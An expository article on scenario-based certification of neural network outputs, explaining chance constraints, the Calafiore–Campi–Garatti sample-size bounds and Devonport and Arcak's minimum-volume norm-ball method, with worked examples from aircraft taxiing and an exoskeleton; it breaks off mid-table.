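# Scenario-Based Certification of Neural Networks by a Norm Ball Likely to Enclose the Output

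## What the ball certifies, and in what sense it is the largest

Scenario-based certification is a statistical method for bounding the outputs of a neural network whose inputs are noisy. An engineer draws random inputs, runs the network on each of them and fits a ball around the results. With enough samples, a theorem from optimization guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the output for a new random input will land in the ball with at least a chosen probability. The method is a form of probabilistic verification, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) describe in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* as the formal analysis of a network's output distribution under a given distribution of inputs. The engineer has to be able to run the network but doesn't need access to its weights.

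For example, *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a Python toolbox for this kind of verification, simulates a Cessna taxiing down a runway with a camera under its right wing. A network called TaxiNet turns each image into two numbers, the cross-track position (the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading angle in degrees. A controller uses them to steer. The simulation adds random noise to every pixel before the network receives the image.

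Let the network be f, the noisy image X and the output Y = f(X). The trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same two numbers, but Y is random because X is. Y is a point in a plane with metres along one axis and degrees along the other. A thousand noisy versions of one view of the runway give a cloud of a thousand points.

An engineer might want to use that cloud for localization, which means finding a region where the outputs fall, and for certification, which in the narrow sense means proving that the outputs are safe, for instance that the position estimate is never off by more than some limit. A ball around the cloud localizes the output. If the ball also lies wholly inside the region of safe outputs, it certifies as well, because a new output is then safe with at least the probability that it lands in the ball.

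Most work on neural network robustness concerns the worst input an adversary could find. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random noise often models reality better and that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic for it. They cite the International Organization for Standardization's safety guide, according to which absolute safety does not exist and the goal is tolerable risk. Random noise can still do harm, and they cite misclassification rates of well over 10 percent from small uniform noise on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs.

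### Norms, balls and ellipses

A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a vector. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the three conditions it must meet: no length is negative and only the zero vector has length zero; multiplying a vector by a number t multiplies its length by |t|; and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The norm ball with centre c and radius r is the set of points within distance r of c:

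{ y : ‖y − c‖ ≤ r }

The ball's shape depends on the norm. In the plane, the Euclidean length √(y₁² + y₂²) gives a disk. If length means the larger of |y₁| and |y₂|, the ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. If it means |y₁| + |y₂|, the ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees.

A disk is an awkward shape for the taxiing aircraft because it treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one degree. If we instead weight the two errors and measure length as √((y₁/2)² + (y₂/10)²), the ball of radius 1 is an ellipse that reaches 2 metres from its centre in one direction and 10 degrees in the other. In any number of dimensions, an ellipsoid is a ball under a weighted Euclidean norm. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, write it as { x : ‖Ax − b‖₂ ≤ 1 }, where the matrix A sets the size, proportions and tilt, and b, given A,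 sets the centre.

The choice of shape can greatly affect how tightly the outputs are enclosed. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) illustrates this with outputs that form a line segment. The smallest disk around the segment has it as a diameter, and almost all of the disk is empty. A thin ellipse can cover the same segment with an arbitrarily small area. However, an ellipse in the plane takes five numbers to describe, compared with three for a disk, and each extra number increases how many samples the guarantee requires.

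### The chance constraint

A ball that had to contain every possible output would often be useless. Gaussian noise on the pixels has no upper limit, so any image at all is possible, including ones that bear no resemblance to a runway. The usual way out is a chance constraint, a requirement that a condition hold with high probability and not always. For the ball, it is

P( ‖f(X) − c‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

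where the tolerance ε is the largest acceptable probability that a new output falls outside. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, present such constraints as a compromise for cases where enforcing a condition for every value of the uncertain data would be too costly or even impossible. Anderson and Sojoudi call a set that satisfies this one an ε-cover.

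A toy network with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the constraint. It only replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) that is a standard component of real networks. The input is uniformly distributed on the segment between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). On the half where the first coordinate is negative, the output is a point (0, t) with t between 0 and 1, and on the other half it is a point (t, 0). The outputs therefore form an L, with one arm along each axis.

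The smallest disk around the whole L has its centre at (0.5, 0.5) and a radius of about 0.707. If we set ε = 0.1, the disk may leave out a tenth of the outputs. The smallest disk then leaves out the same amount at the tip of each arm, and its radius is about 0.636. This solution to the chance-constrained problem is exact, which is possible only because the example is simple enough to solve by hand.

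### Two probabilities

With a real network, the engineer has sampled outputs but no formula for the shape they form, and the sample can be unrepresentative. If ten inputs are drawn for the toy network, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all ten fall on the same half of the segment, which puts all ten outputs on one arm of the L. The smallest disk around them then misses the other arm entirely, and at least half of all future outputs will fall outside it. The engineer could not detect this from the ten points alone.

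So the quality of the fitted ball is itself a matter of chance. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, treat it that way. They define the violation probability of a solution, which for a ball is the true probability V that a new output falls outside, and they stress that V is a random variable, since the solution depends on the draw. No finite sample can make V ≤ ε certain. What the theory delivers is a statement with one probability nested inside another:

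P over the draw of the samples ( V ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The tolerance ε concerns a new input, once the ball is in place. The number β concerns the luck of the sample: it is the largest acceptable probability that the draw was so unrepresentative that the ball fails its tolerance. The quantity 1 − β is the confidence. (The letters vary. Devonport and Arcak write δ for β, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues write Δ for ε.)

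Campi and Garatti give an example of a finished certificate in the plane. The smallest disk enclosing 1,650 independent points contains at least 99 percent of the probability, with at least 99.999 percent confidence. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution the points come from.

The 99.999 percent is the confidence that sampling will produce a disk that contains the next output with probability at least 99 percent. The two risks can be added to give a single bound. Before any sampling, the chance that a new output will fall outside the disk is at most ε + β, here 1.001 percent.

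The certificate also does not limit how far outside the disk the remaining 1 percent of outputs can fall. If a camera delivered ten frames a second, each with fresh noise, a disk that only just met its guarantee would miss an output every ten seconds on average. Nor does the certificate protect against worst-case inputs. An attacker who chooses the pixel noise does not draw it from the distribution the engineer sampled, and Anderson and Sojoudi warn that high-probability certificates may fail completely in that setting. They regard random noise and adversarial noise as separate problems that call for separate methods.

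### "Largest" and "smallest"

In their survey of earlier work, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues describe one scenario-based approach, for which they cite Devonport and Arcak, as determining "the largest norm ball" likely to enclose the output. Taken literally, this can't be right. If a ball encloses the output with probability 0.99, any larger ball with the same centre does so with at least that probability, so there is no largest enclosing ball without a limit on size. Even if there were one, it would give no information about where the outputs are.

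Devonport and Arcak in fact do the opposite. Their subject is reachable sets, the sets of states that a control system can arrive at, but the mathematics carries over to a network's outputs unchanged. They observe that a set can meet its tolerance and still contain a large amount of space that the system never visits, and so they look for the set of smallest volume that satisfies the chance constraint. With samples y₁, …, y_N in place of the constraint, and with a plain ball, the problem becomes

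minimize r over c and r, subject to ‖yᵢ − c‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, N

which is the smallest ball that contains every sample.

The word "largest" does have a place in the calculation. Suppose the engineer fixes the centre in advance, say at the output for the noise-free image, and three samples lie at distances 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7 from it. The radius must be at least 1.1 to take in the second sample, and nothing calls for more. The smallest permissible radius equals the largest sampled distance:

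r = max ‖yᵢ − c‖

The SAVER toolbox uses a rule of this form, and its stated problem is to find the smallest enlargement of a given set. The slip is therefore limited to one descriptive sentence and does not affect the method. The word "largest" may well come from the maximum in the formula, though the paper gives no explanation.

Looking for the largest ball also makes sense on the input side of the network. In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) consider noise confined to a norm ball around a clean image, and search for the largest radius at which the probability of misclassification is still at most ε. They shrink the ball when the certificate fails and grow it when the certificate holds with a margin. A larger radius is better there because it means the network tolerates more noise, whereas a larger ball around the outputs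 means the engineer knows the output less precisely.

The smallest ball is not always the most useful, because safety depends on where a ball lies as well as on its volume. Anderson and Sojoudi found a case in which the smallest ball crossed into the unsafe region while a larger one, centred farther from that region, stayed clear of it.

### Why nobody computes the ball exactly

Given f and the distribution of X, the exact smallest ball that meets the chance constraint is well defined, but it is hard to find, partly because of the shape of the output set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The toy network's L-shaped output set is not convex, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both outputs but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not. That midpoint is also the centre of the smallest disk, so a ball can have a centre that the network never produces.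 One ReLU operation was enough to put a corner in a straight line, and a deep network applies thousands of them in succession. Optimizing over the resulting set is generally intractable, as Anderson and Sojoudi note, because the reliable algorithms of convex optimization no longer apply.

The probability in the chance constraint is another obstacle because it is hard to compute. Checking a single candidate ball requires integrating the density of X over all the inputs that the network maps into the ball. That region has no simple description, and the input space has one dimension per pixel, or 784 for an image of only 28 by 28. Such probabilities can be hard to compute even without a network. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result for a single linear inequality whose coefficients are uniform in a box, which is about as simple as a random constraint gets. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs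 in time polynomial in the dimension and in ln(1/η) can compute the probability that the inequality holds to within an accuracy η. Random simulation can estimate such a probability, but it requires too much computation when the tolerance is small and the optimizer has to check many candidates.

Even if the probabilities were known, the search would still be hard, because the balls that satisfy a chance constraint need not form a convex set. Suppose the network's position estimate is 0 metres in 90 percent of cases, −10 metres in 5 percent and +10 metres in 5 percent, and let ε = 0.05, so that an interval must hold at least 95 percent of the outputs. The intervals from −10 to 0 and from 0 to 10 both satisfy this, since each leaves out only the 5 percent at the opposite extreme. Averaging their centres and radii gives the interval from −5 to 5, which leaves out both extremes and holds only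 90 percent. In a convex problem, averaging two acceptable solutions always gives another acceptable one.

The difficulty disappears when the ball only has to contain particular points. If two balls both contain the point y, then by the triangle inequality so does the ball with their average centre and average radius. Constraints of the form ‖yᵢ − c‖ ≤ r are therefore jointly convex in the centre c and radius r, however complicated the network that produced the yᵢ. Boyd and Vandenberghe make the same distinction for ellipsoids. Finding the smallest-volume ellipsoid around a general set can be hard, because even checking that an ellipsoid covers the set can be hard, but finding the smallest one around finitely many points is a convex program. Finding the smallest ball around finitely many points is also a standard problem, and Källberg's *Minimum Enclosing Balls and Ellipsoids in General Dimensions*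 lists uses ranging from collision detection in video games to clustering in machine learning.

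## 2006–2012: replacing a chance constraint with random samples

The smallest ball around the sampled outputs is useful only if it also satisfies the chance constraint, but the fitting doesn't use that constraint. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi established the connection between the two. In *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), they asked how many randomly drawn constraints a solution must satisfy before it can be expected to violate only a small share of the rest. In *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), they gave an explicit sample size and showed that the method makes a large family of hard control problems solvable in polynomial time. In 2008, Campi and Garatti proved a tighter bound, which is the best possible general bound.

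### The two programs

The method replaces the chance constraint in an optimization problem with N ordinary constraints, one for each random sample. Each sample is called a scenario, and the new problem is called the scenario program.

| | Chance-constrained program | Scenario program |
|---|---|---|
| General form | minimize J(θ) subject to P( g(θ, Z) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε | minimize J(θ) subject to g(θ, zᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N |
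| Norm ball | minimize r subject to P( ‖f(X) − c‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε | minimize r subject to ‖yᵢ − c‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, N |

Here θ stands for the d scalar decision variables and Z for the uncertain quantity. For a ball, θ consists of the centre c and the radius r, so a network with n outputs gives d = n + 1, and two outputs give d = 3. The tolerance ε affects the scenario program only through the number of samples N, because a smaller tolerance requires more samples.

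The samples must be independent draws from the distribution that will produce future inputs. Successive frames from one camera violate this if their noise is correlated. An engineer who draws several batches and keeps the one that gives the smallest ball also loses the guarantee, because the chosen batch is no longer a typical draw. The distribution can remain unknown, and Calafiore and Campi point out that in some applications the samples arrive as observations.

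The constraint must also be convex in the decision variables for each fixed value of the uncertain quantity. The constraint that a ball contains the network's output meets this condition for any network. The constraint doesn't have to be convex in the uncertain quantity, which is why the method works for neural networks.

The scenario program must also have a single solution. The smallest Euclidean ball around a set of points is always unique, but the smallest square may not be. For example, a square with sides of length 4 around the points (0, 0) and (4, 0) can slide up or down by 2 units from its middle position and still contain both. A tie-break rule, fixed in advance, selects one solution. Campi and Garatti pick the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Calafiore and Campi allow any sequence of convex criteria that ends in a single choice, such as the smallest first coordinate and then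 the smallest second coordinate.

### The average violation

The smallest disk around a thousand points in general position touches only two or three of them, and deleting all the others would not change it. A sample whose removal changes the solution is called a support sample. The theory depends on a scenario program having at most d support samples, however large N is.

Calafiore and Campi prove this with a geometric argument by contradiction. A shorter proof uses Helly's theorem, which states that if every d + 1 members of a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then the whole family shares a point.

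Each sample yᵢ defines a convex set of acceptable pairs (c, r), those with ‖yᵢ − c‖ ≤ r. Let H be the set of pairs better than the solution, meaning those with a smaller radius, or with an equal radius but ranked higher by the tie-break rule. H is also convex. No pair lies in H and in every sample set, since it would then be a better solution than the optimum. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of these sets must then have no point in common. H must be one of them, because the solution lies in all the sample sets. The other d are sample sets, and their samples are enough to rule out any better solution. Deleting any other sample therefore leaves the solution unchanged, so only these d can be support samples.

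A counting argument bounds the average violation. Suppose the engineer draws N + 1 outputs and, for each one in turn, fits the ball to the other N and checks whether that ball contains the output left out. If an output falls outside the ball fitted to the others, putting it back must change the ball, so it is a support sample of the full set. The full set has at most d support samples, so at most d of the N + 1 checks can fail, whatever the outputs are.

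Since the draws are independent and come from one distribution, they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. No output is more likely than another to fail its check, so the chance that any particular check fails is at most d/(N + 1). But each check reproduces the engineer's real situation, with a ball fitted to N outputs and one new output still to come. Its chance of failure is the violation probability V averaged over all possible draws:

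E[V] ≤ d / (N + 1)

For a disk fitted to 324 samples, the average is at most 3/325, or about 0.92 percent. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the same inequality from conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new observation against earlier ones.

Even when the average is low, an occasional draw can be bad. Calafiore and Campi derived a confidence level from the average using Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. The resulting bound, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, is valid but requires far more samples than necessary. For a disk with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires 5,999,999.

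### The exact bound

The 2006 paper brought the number down by bounding the probability of a bad draw directly:

P( V > ε ) ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N − d)

where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d samples from N. This bound can still be useless. For Campi and Garatti's disk around 1,650 points, with its tolerance of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 48.4, which says nothing about a probability. Their 99.999 percent confidence comes from a sharper bound:

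P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i)

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

The coin tosses are easiest to explain for a network with a single output. The ball is then an interval from the smallest sampled output to the largest, and d is 2. If the output has a continuous distribution, it can be rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The N samples divide this range into N + 1 gaps, and the interval leaves out the gap at each end. By symmetry, the total length of any two gaps has the same distribution, so the two end gaps are as likely to total more than ε as the top two gaps are. The top two gaps total more than ε exactly when at most one sample falls in the top ε of the range, which corresponds to getting fewer than two heads.

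Campi and Garatti's general proof begins with problems that have exactly d support samples with probability one, which they call fully supported. The first d samples, taken alone, produce a solution with some violation probability v. They are the support samples of the whole draw if the other N − d samples all satisfy that solution, and this has probability (1 − v)^(N − d). By exchangeability, each of the C(N, d) possible groups of d samples is equally likely to be the support group, so

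E[ (1 − v)^(N − d) ] = 1 / C(N, d)

This holds for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution of v satisfies all these equations at once: P(v ≤ α) = α^d. Adding up the bad draws over all the groups then gives

P( V > ε ) = C(N, d) ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − α)^(N − d) · d · α^(d − 1) dα

and repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum.

For fully supported problems the bound is therefore an equality. Campi and Garatti's example is the strip of smallest vertical width that contains a set of points in the plane. Finding the smallest disk that contains the points is not a fully supported problem, because two points alone determine the disk if they lie far apart and all the others cluster near the midpoint between them. When a problem is not fully supported, the sum can overstate the risk but never understates it.

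Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, proves this by giving every sample a random label. When a solution has fewer than d support samples, Calafiore pads the set to d with the highest-labelled remaining samples. A new sample then counts as a violation if it changes either the solution or the padded set. This makes the padded problem fully supported, so the binomial formula applies to it exactly. Its violation probability is at least as high as that of the original problem, so the formula is an upper bound for the original.

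Repeated outputs complicate the proof. A ReLU network can return the same value for many different inputs, and if a sample contains two copies of a boundary point, removing one doesn't change the solution. Campi and Garatti handle such cases by shifting the constraints by small random amounts and letting the shifts go to zero. Their argument requires the set of acceptable solutions to have an interior. For enclosing balls it always does, because the radius can always be increased.

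Calafiore also found an error in the 2008 paper. Campi and Garatti had remarked, without proof, that their bound still holds when some draws give a program with no solution. Calafiore's counterexample has one decision variable and two equally likely constraints that contradict each other. With two samples and a tolerance of 0.4, the remark implies at most a 0.36 chance of obtaining a solution whose violation probability exceeds the tolerance, but the true chance is 0.5. The correct bound for such problems uses d + 1 in place of d. The error does not affect enclosing balls, because any finite set of points fits inside a large enough ball.

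### How many samples are enough

Once the engineer has chosen ε and β, a computer can find the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β. For a disk with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, the sum is 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ at N = 323 and 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ at N = 324, so 324 samples are enough.

Later papers often use an explicit formula instead. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give

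N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d )

while Devonport and Arcak use

N ≥ (1/ε) (e/(e − 1)) ( ln(1/β) + d )

where e is about 2.718, so that the factor e/(e − 1) is about 1.58 instead of 2.

Calafiore obtains the factor 2 from the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for the tails of a binomial distribution. The smaller factor comes from a different estimate in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013), which contains a free parameter a ≥ 1. Each term of the binomial sum has i ≤ d − 1, so multiplying it by a^(d − 1 − i) cannot make it smaller. Extending the sum to i = N only adds to it. By the binomial theorem, the enlarged sum equals

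a^(d − 1) (1 − ε + ε/a)^N

Setting a = e and using the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) gives Devonport and Arcak's formula, but with d − 1 in place of d, so their version requires slightly more samples than necessary. Other values of a can reduce the number further. For the disk, a value of about 9 lowers it to 350.

| Way of choosing N | Samples for a disk with ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Average violation and Markov's inequality (2005) | 5,999,999 |
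| Bound of 2006, solved numerically | 563 |
| (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 581 |
| (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/β) + d) | 460 |
| Binomial sum, solved numerically | 324 |

For this disk, the first explicit formula is loose enough to require more samples than the 2006 bound. The difference between 581 and 324 samples matters even when running the network takes little compute, because adding points can enlarge the smallest ball around a sample but never shrink it. Using the looser formula therefore tends to produce a larger ball for the same stated guarantee.

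N grows roughly as 1/ε because a region with probability ε receives, on average, one sample in every 1/ε. Reducing the tolerance for the disk from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the exact requirement from 324 samples to 1,649, about five times as many. Calafiore notes that standard bounds from statistical learning theory grow faster, essentially as 1/ε².

Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional samples. The chance that N samples all miss a region of probability ε is (1 − ε)^N, which is roughly e^(−εN) and shrinks exponentially as N increases. The engineer can therefore make β ten times smaller by adding a modest number of samples. For the disk, going from β = 10⁻⁵ to β = 10⁻¹⁰ raises the requirement from 324 samples to 570. Campi and colleagues suggest choosing a β of 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, which they regard as zero in practice.

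None of these calculations depend on the number of weights, layers or inputs in the network. The network only supplies the points yᵢ, and the proof depends on how many of them can be support samples. That number depends on the dimension of the output. A classifier with ten outputs has d = 11, and for the same ε and β, Devonport and Arcak's formula gives 713 samples whether the input image has 784 pixels or a million. Testing the inputs on a regular grid would be infeasible, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

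A large network still takes longer to run on each sample, and a network that amplifies noise produces a larger ball. The theorem bounds the probability that an output falls outside the ball, but not the ball's radius.

### Feasible but not optimal

With confidence 1 − β, the fitted ball satisfies the chance constraint, so it is feasible for the original program. It is generally not the smallest feasible ball, because the scenario program requires it to contain every sample even though the chance constraint would allow it to leave some out.

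The difference is easy to calculate for the toy ReLU network, whose outputs lie evenly along an L with arms of length 1. For ε = 0.05, the smallest disk that meets the chance constraint cuts off the last 0.05 of each arm and has a radius of about 0.672. If the engineer instead fits a disk to samples, its diameter runs from the outermost sample on one arm to the outermost sample on the other. With 324 samples, the radius is typically about 0.703, close to the 0.707 of the disk around the whole L. On average, the fitted disk leaves out 2/325 of the outputs, or about 0.6 percent, while the tolerance allows 5 percent. Since only two samples determine the disk, the chance that it leaves out more than 5 percent is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a ninth of the theorem's upper bound.

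Devonport and Arcak saw similar overcoverage when they simulated a motorized leg brace that helps its user stand up. They required their ellipsoids to contain 95 percent of the probability. The ellipsoids contained between 99.3 and 99.8 percent of more than 46,000 fresh samples.

Calafiore gives limits on how far the sampled solution can be from the optimal one. For a disk fitted to 324 samples, the radius is at least that of the optimal disk for a tolerance of 5 percent, with confidence 1 − β. With the same confidence, it is at most that of the optimal disk for a tolerance of about 3 in 100 million. The upper limit holds because a disk chosen in advance with that tolerance would almost certainly contain all 324 samples, so the smallest disk around them could be no larger. For the L, the two limits are only 5 percent apart. For an output distribution with long tails, they can be very far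 apart, and a single extreme sample can double the radius.

The sampled ball can also be much smaller than one that covers every possible output. Calafiore and Campi illustrate this with a constraint on a single number x that usually requires x ≥ 0 but, with probability one in a million, requires x ≥ 1,000,000. Satisfying every case means setting x to 1,000,000, while a chance constraint with any tolerance above one in a million allows x = 0. With 324 samples, the chance of drawing the rare case is only 0.03 percent, so the scenario program will almost always return 0 too.

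If outlying samples make the ball too large, the engineer can discard some of them and draw more to keep the guarantee. Calafiore proves that this can bring the sampled optimum as close as desired to the chance-constrained optimum, although finding the best samples to discard can take a lot of computation.

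## 2020: the smallest norm ball around sampled outcomes

The scenario theorems apply to any convex program, and the engineer chooses the shape of the enclosing set. Devonport and Arcak, control engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the theorems to build a complete method for enclosing sampled points in a norm ball, such as an ellipsoid or a box. The method fits the set's centre, size and proportions at the same time.

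The 2020 method was designed to estimate the reachable sets of dynamical systems. A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a later time, given its possible starting states, control inputs and outside disturbances. Computing this set exactly is impossible even for some simple systems, and the faster approximate methods work only for certain kinds of equations. Often the engineer has no equations, only a large simulation model or a physical experiment.

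Devonport and Arcak therefore make the starting state, the inputs and the disturbances random, run the system N times and keep the N final states. The method uses nothing else about the system, so an engineer can also apply it to the sampled outputs of a neural network. The number of state variables, n, then becomes the number of outputs.

### Minimizing the volume

The method looks for a set of the form

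{ y : ‖Ay − b‖ₚ ≤ 1 }

where A is a symmetric n × n matrix with positive eigenvalues and b is a vector. The p-norm of a vector v is (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and for p = ∞ it is the largest of the |vᵢ|. Setting p = 2 gives ellipsoids. With a single output the set is the interval |ay − b| ≤ 1, which has its centre at b/a and a length of 2/a, so a larger a means a shorter interval.

The same holds in n dimensions. The map from y to Ay − b carries the set onto the unit ball and multiplies every volume by det A, the determinant of A. Hence

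volume of the set = (volume of the unit ball) / det A

and the logarithm of the volume is a constant minus log det A. Minimizing −log det A therefore minimizes the volume. Devonport and Arcak call −log det A a proxy, and justify it for norms other than the Euclidean one by a rough comparison between norms. They could have claimed more. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, state the volume formula for an arbitrary norm, so for any fixed p the two minimizations have the same solution.

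The chance-constrained program is

minimize −log det A over A and b, subject to P( ‖AY − b‖ₚ ≤ 1 ) ≥ 1 − ε

and the scenario program is

minimize −log det A over A and b, subject to ‖Ayᵢ − b‖ₚ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N

The scenario program is convex because −log det A is convex and each constraint limits the norm of an expression that is linear in A and b. The program uses b instead of the centre c = A⁻¹b because a constraint written as ‖A(yᵢ − c)‖ₚ ≤ 1 would contain the product of the unknowns A and c and would no longer be convex.

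Minimizing volume also means the engineer doesn't have to choose how to weight the outputs against each other. With a plain ball, the engineer would have to decide how many degrees of the taxiing aircraft's heading error count as much as a metre of position error. The program instead finds the weighting from the data, and the choice of units doesn't affect which ellipsoid is smallest, because changing units multiplies all volumes by the same factor.

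Volume is a poor objective when the outputs lie in a flat subset of the output space, as they do for the many classifiers whose last step converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ever thinner ellipsoids can enclose such outputs, so the volume can get arbitrarily close to zero and the program has no solution. The engineer can avoid this by leaving out one of the probabilities, which the others determine, or by putting an upper limit on the eigenvalues of A.

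### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose p, the tolerance ε and the confidence 1 − β, and fix the distribution of the random inputs.
2. Count the decision variables d and compute N = (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/β) + d), rounded up.
3. Draw N independent inputs and run the system or network on each.
4. Solve the scenario program with a convex solver and keep A and b.

The sample-size theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the resulting set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε. The engineer only has to compute ‖Ay − b‖ₚ to check whether a later output y lies in the set. The published paper contains two misprints. The inequality in the chance constraint is reversed, and the algorithm's output line has Ax + b instead of Ax − b.

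Devonport and Arcak point out that the need for independent samples rules out active learning, in which earlier results determine where to sample next. An engineer who sees an extreme output and samples more inputs near the one that caused it may learn something useful about the network but loses the guarantee.

Solving the program is rarely the slow part. *Computation of Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoids*, a paper from the early 2000s, describes a solver that fitted an ellipsoid to 30,000 points in 30 dimensions in under 30 seconds on a personal computer. A network with 30 outputs would need only 16,318 samples for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

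### Counting the variables

A symmetric n × n matrix is determined by its n diagonal entries and the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, so it has n(n + 1)/2 free numbers. The vector b adds n more, so d = n(n + 1)/2 + n.

Requiring A to be symmetric excludes no ellipsoids. Güler and Gürtuna (2007) explain in *The extremal volume ellipsoids of convex bodies* that any invertible matrix is the product of a symmetric positive definite matrix and a rotation or reflection, which leaves a Euclidean ball unchanged. They also show that at most n(n + 3)/2 points of contact determine the smallest ellipsoid around a convex body, and this bound equals d. For other norms, the restriction matters. In the plane with p = ∞, for example, no symmetric positive definite A produces a square rotated by 45 degrees.

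If A is diagonal, it has only n free numbers and d = 2n, and the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For a plain ball of radius r, A is the identity matrix divided by r and b is c/r, so d = n + 1. Then −log det A equals n log r, and the program again minimizes the radius.

With a diagonal A and p = ∞, the program can be solved by hand. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the diagonal entries. The constraint ‖Ay − b‖∞ ≤ 1 means that |aⱼyⱼ − bⱼ| ≤ 1 for every coordinate j, so each yⱼ must lie in an interval of length 2/aⱼ. Each term of the objective, −log a₁ − … − log aₙ, involves only one coordinate, so the program splits into n separate problems, each of which is to find the shortest interval that contains the sampled values of one output. That interval runs from the smallest sampled value to the largest, so the solution is a box that can be computed in one pass through the data.

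The number of samples depends strongly on the shape when there are many outputs. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives:

| Outputs n | Plain ball, d = n + 1 | Axis-aligned ellipsoid or box, d = 2n | General ellipsoid, d = n(n + 1)/2 + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 751 | 783 | 814 |
| 6 | 878 | 1,036 | 1,510 |
| 10 | 1,004 | 1,289 | 2,713 |
| 1,000 | 32,327 | 63,935 | 15,867,883 |

With few outputs, the extra samples are usually worth taking. Suppose a network's two outputs fill a thin ellipse, 2 units long and 0.2 wide, tilted by 45 degrees. The ellipse has an area of 0.31. The smallest box around it has an area of 2.02, and the smallest axis-aligned ellipse is a disk with an area of 3.14, ten times that of the tilted one. Allowing the tilt requires 31 more samples. For a classifier with ten outputs, the general ellipsoid needs 2,713 samples, about twice as many as the box, but running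 a network that many times still takes little computation.

With a thousand outputs, as in a classifier with a thousand categories, the general ellipsoid requires almost 16 million runs. Storing the results in double precision would take about 127 gigabytes, and the solver would have to solve for 501,500 unknowns under 16 million constraints. The box requires 63,935 runs, and the computer has to keep only the smallest and largest value of each output so far, but the box ignores every correlation between outputs. A compromise is to estimate the ellipsoid's proportions and tilt from a separate batch of samples and treat them as fixed. The main batch then determines only a centre and a radius, so d = n + 1.

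Another way to reduce the number of samples is to enclose only the outputs that matter. *DaDRA* (Mejia, Devonport and Arcak, 2021), a Python library for data-driven reachability analysis, implements the norm-ball method, draws the samples in parallel and lets the user restrict the analysis to chosen variables. For a 12-state model of a quadrotor drone, the general ellipsoid requires 3,504 samples at the same ε and β, but 941 are enough to enclose only the drone's position. The simulation still runs with all 12 states, but the guarantee covers only the three position coordinates.

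Mejia and colleagues used the library to tune a quadrotor's controller. They computed a reachable set, compared it with a region the drone had to avoid, adjusted the controller and repeated the process. Each attempt has its own chance β of an unrepresentative sample, so repetition raises the chance that at least one set fails its tolerance. With β = 10⁻⁹, that chance is still at most one in a million after a thousand attempts with fresh samples.

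### The exoskeleton experiment

The leg brace in Devonport and Arcak's experiment is meant for people with paraplegia. In *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-To-Stand Movement* (2018), Narvaez-Aroche, Packard and colleagues had modelled the brace and its user as three rigid links for the shanks, thighs and torso, with joints at the ankles, knees and hips. A feedback controller brings the user upright in 3.5 seconds. The model has six states and 12 uncertain parameters: the mass, moment of inertia, length and centre of mass of each link. The parameter ranges correspond to a change of up to 5 percent in the user's weight, so the torso, for instance, weighs between 42.3 and 46.8 kilograms.

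Devonport and Arcak drew the 12 parameters uniformly from these ranges and fitted ellipsoids to the states at the start, the midpoint and the end of the movement. They set ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. They then measured the coverage on 46,052 fresh samples, enough to ensure with 99.99 percent confidence that a measured coverage is at most one percentage point too high.

| | General ellipsoid | Axis-aligned ellipsoid |
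|---|---|---|
| Decision variables d | 27 | 12 |
| Samples N | 1,510 | 1,036 |
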